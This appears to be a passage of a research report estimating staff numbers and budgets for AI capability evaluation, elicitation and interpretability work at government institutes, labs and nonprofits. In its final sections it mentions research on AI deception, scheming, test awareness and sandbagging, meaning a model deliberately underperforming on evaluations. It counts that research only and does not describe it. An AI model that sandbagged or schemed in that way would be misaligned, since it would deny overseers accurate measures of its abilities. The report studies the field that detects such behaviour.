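| EU AI Office | €3 million, contractors only (B) | 2026 | Over 140 (A) | 10–15 (C) | 2–8 (C) |
| METR | $15–24 million (B) | 2026 | About 40 (B) | About 12 (C) | 2–6 (C) |
| Apollo Research | – | 2026 | 25–40 (C) | 2–4 (C) | 0–2 (C) |
| Anthropic, evaluation teams | $13–86 million, red team only (C) | 2026 | – | 25–45 (C) | 5–23 (C) |
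| OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI | – | 2026 | – | 37–69 (C) | 7–35 (C) |
| Epoch AI | $8–11 million from its main donor (B) | 2026 | About 25 (B) | 6–12 (C) | 1–2 (C) |
| FAR.AI | $10 million (B) | 2026 | – | 3–12 (C) | 0–2 (C) |
| Goodfire | $50 million (B) | 2026 | About 39 (B) | 0 | 0 |
| Company interpretability teams | $26–65 million, staff only (C) | 2026 | 33–81 (C) | 0 | 0 |
| Alignment Project | $18 million (B) | 2026–28 | 60 projects (A) | Under 2% of the above (C) | – |

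The budget figure for the UK AI Security Institute dates from before it left the science department. The Alignment Project's figure is the £27 million the institute announced, spread over two years. The part that goes to measuring capability would pay for only one or two people at the institute's cost per person, so the totals below leave it out.

On the middle count, the nine evaluation rows add up to about 155 to 250 people. Governments employ 70 to 95 of them, AI companies 62 to 114, and independent organisations 23 to 40. The narrow count comes to about 30 to 120.

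The total misses some evaluators. The American intelligence agencies don't publish their staff numbers, and the table has no rows for university groups, Chinese companies, or specialist firms such as Irregular and SecureBio. The EU row leaves out the AI Office's contractors because several of them have their own rows.

Nearly all the A and B grades are for money and the wide count. Every middle and narrow count above zero has a C, because it depends on how people divide their time at work. An organisation could double its elicitation work by moving staff from writing benchmarks to improving scaffolds, and none of its published figures would change.

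### Money per technical employee

Only a few organisations have usable figures for both money and technical staff. The table shows the money per technical staff member for each, and adds the Institute for Progress's plan for a fully equipped American centre.

| Organisation | Annual money | Technical staff | Money per technical employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | $88 million | Over 100 | Up to $880,000 |
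| METR | $15–24 million | About 26 | $580,000–920,000 |
| US centre, as planned | $84 million | About 149 | $560,000 |
| FAR.AI | $10 million | 15–30 | $330,000–670,000 |

These figures show spending per technical employee, not salaries. The British institute spends more per technical employee than the American plan would, even though its pay is capped, because its budget also covers grants, computing and about 150 other staff. Its budget comes to about $350,000 per person across all 250 employees. METR pays its researchers far more but has few other employees and gets free use of companies' models. The upper end of its range is partly circular because it comes from an assumed average salary.

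The American centre's current budget doesn't belong in this comparison because the estimate of its staff relies partly on that budget. Goodfire doesn't belong either, because investors provided much of its $50 million a year so it could hire more people. Divided among its 39 employees, that money would come to about $1.3 million each.

At $600,000 to $900,000 per person, the 155 to 250 capability evaluators would cost roughly $90–225 million a year, and the elicitation part of their work $20–110 million. The true cost could be higher, because company staff also receive equity. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* mentions budgets of "tens of millions" for evaluation and red-teaming at companies and independent organisations, but gives no source. By the same calculation, those employers account for $50–140 million of the total, which is roughly compatible with the review's figure.

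In interpretability, Goodfire and the three company teams together cost $76–115 million a year. That excludes the company teams' computing costs and all university research, but includes Goodfire's commercial work. As far as outsiders can tell, then, the two fields cost similar amounts.

### Do money or senior people limit growth?

MATS Research, which runs fellowships for people entering AI safety, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They described a shortage of senior researchers who could supervise others. Many talented junior people want to join the field, but each senior researcher can mentor only a few of them before the quality of the work suffers. Organisations therefore hire people who need little supervision, even when they have money for more staff.

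Because supervisors are scarce and a bad hire takes up their time, employers rely heavily on having worked with a candidate or on a recommendation from a trusted colleague. Some interviewees found three-month fellowships too short to tell whether a researcher was truly independent. A few larger organisations had enough supervisors but faced internal limits on headcount.

A simple model shows how supervision can limit growth. Suppose an evaluation team has four senior researchers who can each supervise three juniors, for a total of 16 people. If its funding doubled but it still had four seniors, it could raise pay or buy more computing, but it couldn't take on another junior. If three of the 12 juniors became able to supervise after two years, the team would have seven seniors and room for 21 juniors. Growing from 16 to 28 people over those two years would be about 32 per cent a year.

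If only one of the 12 juniors reached that level, growth would be about 12 per cent a year. With two, it would be about 22 per cent, close to the 21 per cent that McAleese estimated for the field. The model leaves out departures, which would slow growth further, and experienced recruits from other fields, who would speed it up.

Elicitation probably depends on supervision more than most research does. Much of the skill is judging whether a model failed because it lacked an ability or because the test was faulty, and people learn this by reading failed runs with someone experienced. Interviewees told MATS Research that AI tools already help senior engineers more than junior ones, who often accept poor code without noticing. An AI agent could try hundreds of prompts overnight, but someone would still have to decide when the testers had tried hard enough.

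MATS Research describes its findings as a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study. It also relies on donations and benefits if people believe that fellowships help employers find staff. But its main finding is more believable because it is awkward for an organisation that trains junior researchers.

The evaluation organisations mostly fit the pattern. METR had $71 million in new commitments and still struggled to hire researchers. The British institute has a large budget, but its pay ceiling limits whom it can attract, so money and people are hard to separate there. Apollo Research was short of money at the end of 2024, before it took on investors. Money now seems to be the tighter limit mainly for small organisations, academics and the American centre.

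Higher pay helps one employer more than it helps the field. If METR hires an experienced tester from the British institute, the total number of testers stays the same. The total may later shrink if the institute has to turn away three juniors whom that person would have supervised. Embedding senior evaluators inside AI companies also leaves them less time to train people at their own organizations.

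### Is evaluation larger or smaller than interpretability?

By McAleese's raw figures, evaluation appears smaller than interpretability, with 100 people to 122. But that result depends on his count of 50 technical staff at the UK AI Security Institute, which itself reports more than 100. Using the institute's figure puts evaluation ahead by 150 to 122, even without counting testers at AI companies.

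The organisation table also shows more people in capability evaluation than in interpretability. Capability evaluation has 155 to 250 people. Interpretability has 125 to 173, of whom 72 to 120 are at Goodfire and the company interpretability teams, and 53 are listed by McAleese at smaller interpretability organisations and university groups. The ranges overlap slightly, and a fuller count of universities could reverse the order.

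The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* provides the best evidence that evaluation is smaller than interpretability, listing at least 150 people in capability evaluation and at least 384 in interpretability. Double counting alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because the average interpretability researcher would have to appear in about two and a half entries and the average evaluator in only one. But the review gives no maximum for evaluation and leaves out many general capability tests, so the real gap must be narrower than these figures suggest.

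The headcount for evaluation depends as much on the definition as on the data. At least 90 people in the review work on tests of deception, scheming and awareness of being tested, and another 100 work on red-teaming. Including them makes evaluation roughly as large as interpretability. For inability arguments, most of them are better left out, because their work measures what a model tends to do rather than what it can do.

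Neither claim about size is safe to repeat without saying which count it uses. The evidence does rule out a very large difference in the number of specialists at the main organisations. One field could have five times as many as the other only if several rows contained big errors.

### Is elicitation a small part of either?

The organisation table can't be used to answer this for evaluation. For most organisations, its narrow count is assumed to be between a fifth and a half of the middle count, so dividing one by the other would only reproduce that assumption.

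Published research offers a more independent check. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists 32 different outputs under capability evaluations, two of them twice. Judging by their titles, two of the 32 are mainly about elicitation methods: *The Elicitation Game* and a paper on tampering with models to test them more rigorously. If staff time were divided the same way, about 6 per cent of the 150 people, or nine, would work on such methods.

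Nine is probably too low even as a count of specialists, because governments and companies keep some methods secret. It also leaves out the everyday work of fixing prompts and tools during a test, which rarely leads to a paper. Elicitation is a small research field but could take up a large part of evaluators' time. The specialist count is more useful to a funder who wants better methods, while a manager planning a test campaign needs to know how much of evaluators' time elicitation takes.

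The review's closest heading to elicitation research may be "Science of Evals", which the reviewers list among agendas known to be inactive. At least six titles in the review contain some form of "elicit", but only two of those papers, *The Elicitation Game* and *Unsupervised Elicitation*, are about getting a model to perform tasks as well as it can. *Unsupervised Elicitation* tries to do this without human labels. The other titles include papers on drawing out secret knowledge, hidden traits and cheating.

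Elicitation is a much smaller part of interpretability. The 20 to 40 people in the entry on extracting what a model knows from its internal activations have a different goal, which is mainly to find out what a model believes when its answers are false. Work on detecting sandbagging is closer to elicitation because testers can learn from it that a score is too low, though not how high the score should be. To find that out, they have to get the model to perform the task, for example by fine-tuning it, and the people who do this usually count as evaluators.
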